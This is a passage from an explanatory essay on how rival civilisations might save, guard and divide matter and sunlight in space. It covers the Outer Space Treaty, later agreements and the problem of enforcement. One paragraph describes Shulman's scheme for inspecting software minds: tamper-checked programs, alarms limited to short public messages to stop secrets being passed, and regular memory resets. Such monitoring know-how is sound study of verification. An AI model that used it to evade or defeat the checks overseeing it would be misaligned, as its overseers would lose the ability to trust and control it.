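Bennett and colleagues reply that a civilisation could take this second step early too. It could enclose some of the background radiation in a container, use that radiation as the cold object and recover the benefit later. The radiation is so thin that, by a rough calculation, the container would have to be about 200 kilometres wide to absorb most of the entropy from the two small blocks. They also warn that a more realistic model of the far future might undermine both sides' conclusions.

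The two papers agree that rival civilisations gain by taking control of matter early, whether they plan to compute now or later. In the reply, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize matter that has no other use, since that matter could become containers.

#### Guarding what is saved

Anyone who saves energy for billions of years has to protect it from those who would use it immediately. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their hypothesis fails if a civilisation cannot defend its territory. They also assume that the civilisation has solved its internal disputes, because one impatient faction could start using the saved energy.

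Guarding a store of matter and energy would use little of it. Guards using as much power as humanity does today would need about 1.7 × 10³² joules over 270 billion years. That is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the energy in the Sun's mass, if the civilisation can convert mass into energy. Letting the stars shine would also waste little of their mass-energy, since a typical star loses less than 0.1 percent of its mass as light. Making the guard strong enough is harder, because a small guard might face a rival using the whole output of a star.

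The expansion of space should isolate typical clusters of galaxies from each other in about 120 billion years. After that, no invader could arrive from outside a cluster, but rivals within it would remain a danger.

### Agreements on dividing space

The main existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space, and Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do there.

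The treaty does not specify who owns material once someone has removed it. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and several partners signed in 2020, state that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for a future system to share the benefits, but few states have joined it.

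This ambiguity matters little for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it would matter a great deal for Mercury, where a company could remove half the planet without claiming the ground. The law has a larger gap on sunlight, because a swarm close to the Sun could block sunlight from everyone else without its owner claiming any territory. Article IX requires states to show "due regard" for each other's interests, but sets no limit on how much light one of them may collect.

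A United Nations working group has been drafting recommended principles for the use of space resources and aims to finish in 2027. These recommendations would not bind a state that rejected them. A lasting division of the solar system would probably also need separate rules for light and matter, since equal shares of the planets would be of little use to a party left without sunlight.

#### Whether anyone could enforce a division

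Large violations would be easy to see within the solar system, because waste heat would reveal a large swarm, but responding in time would be difficult. If industry in space doubled every eight months, a party that broke the agreement would nearly triple in size after a year without opposition. Inspectors would have to act within a fraction of a doubling time.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for software minds that do not trust each other. Each side would contribute copies of its members, and the team would run inside a program that both sides could check for tampering. Any member could raise an alarm, but only through short public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets. Both sides would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they forgot what they had seen. The scheme works only if each side can verify the hardware as well as the program, and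 if the parties together are strong enough to punish a violator.

Enforcement between stars would be much harder. Sending a warning to even the nearest star and receiving a reply would take more than eight years, enough for twelve doublings at the same rate, or growth by a factor of about 4,000. Hanson argues that a central power can restrain early settlers only while its own growth lets it send richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake them. As that growth slows, threats and rewards from home become less effective.

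Sandberg likewise warns that settlers need ground rules before they lose contact, even though he thinks fast expansion would use few resources. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could last if they included a means of enforcement, for example in the design of the probes. Every party able to launch would have to accept that design before the first probes left, because a single party that launched early and in secret could put its probes beyond anyone's reach.
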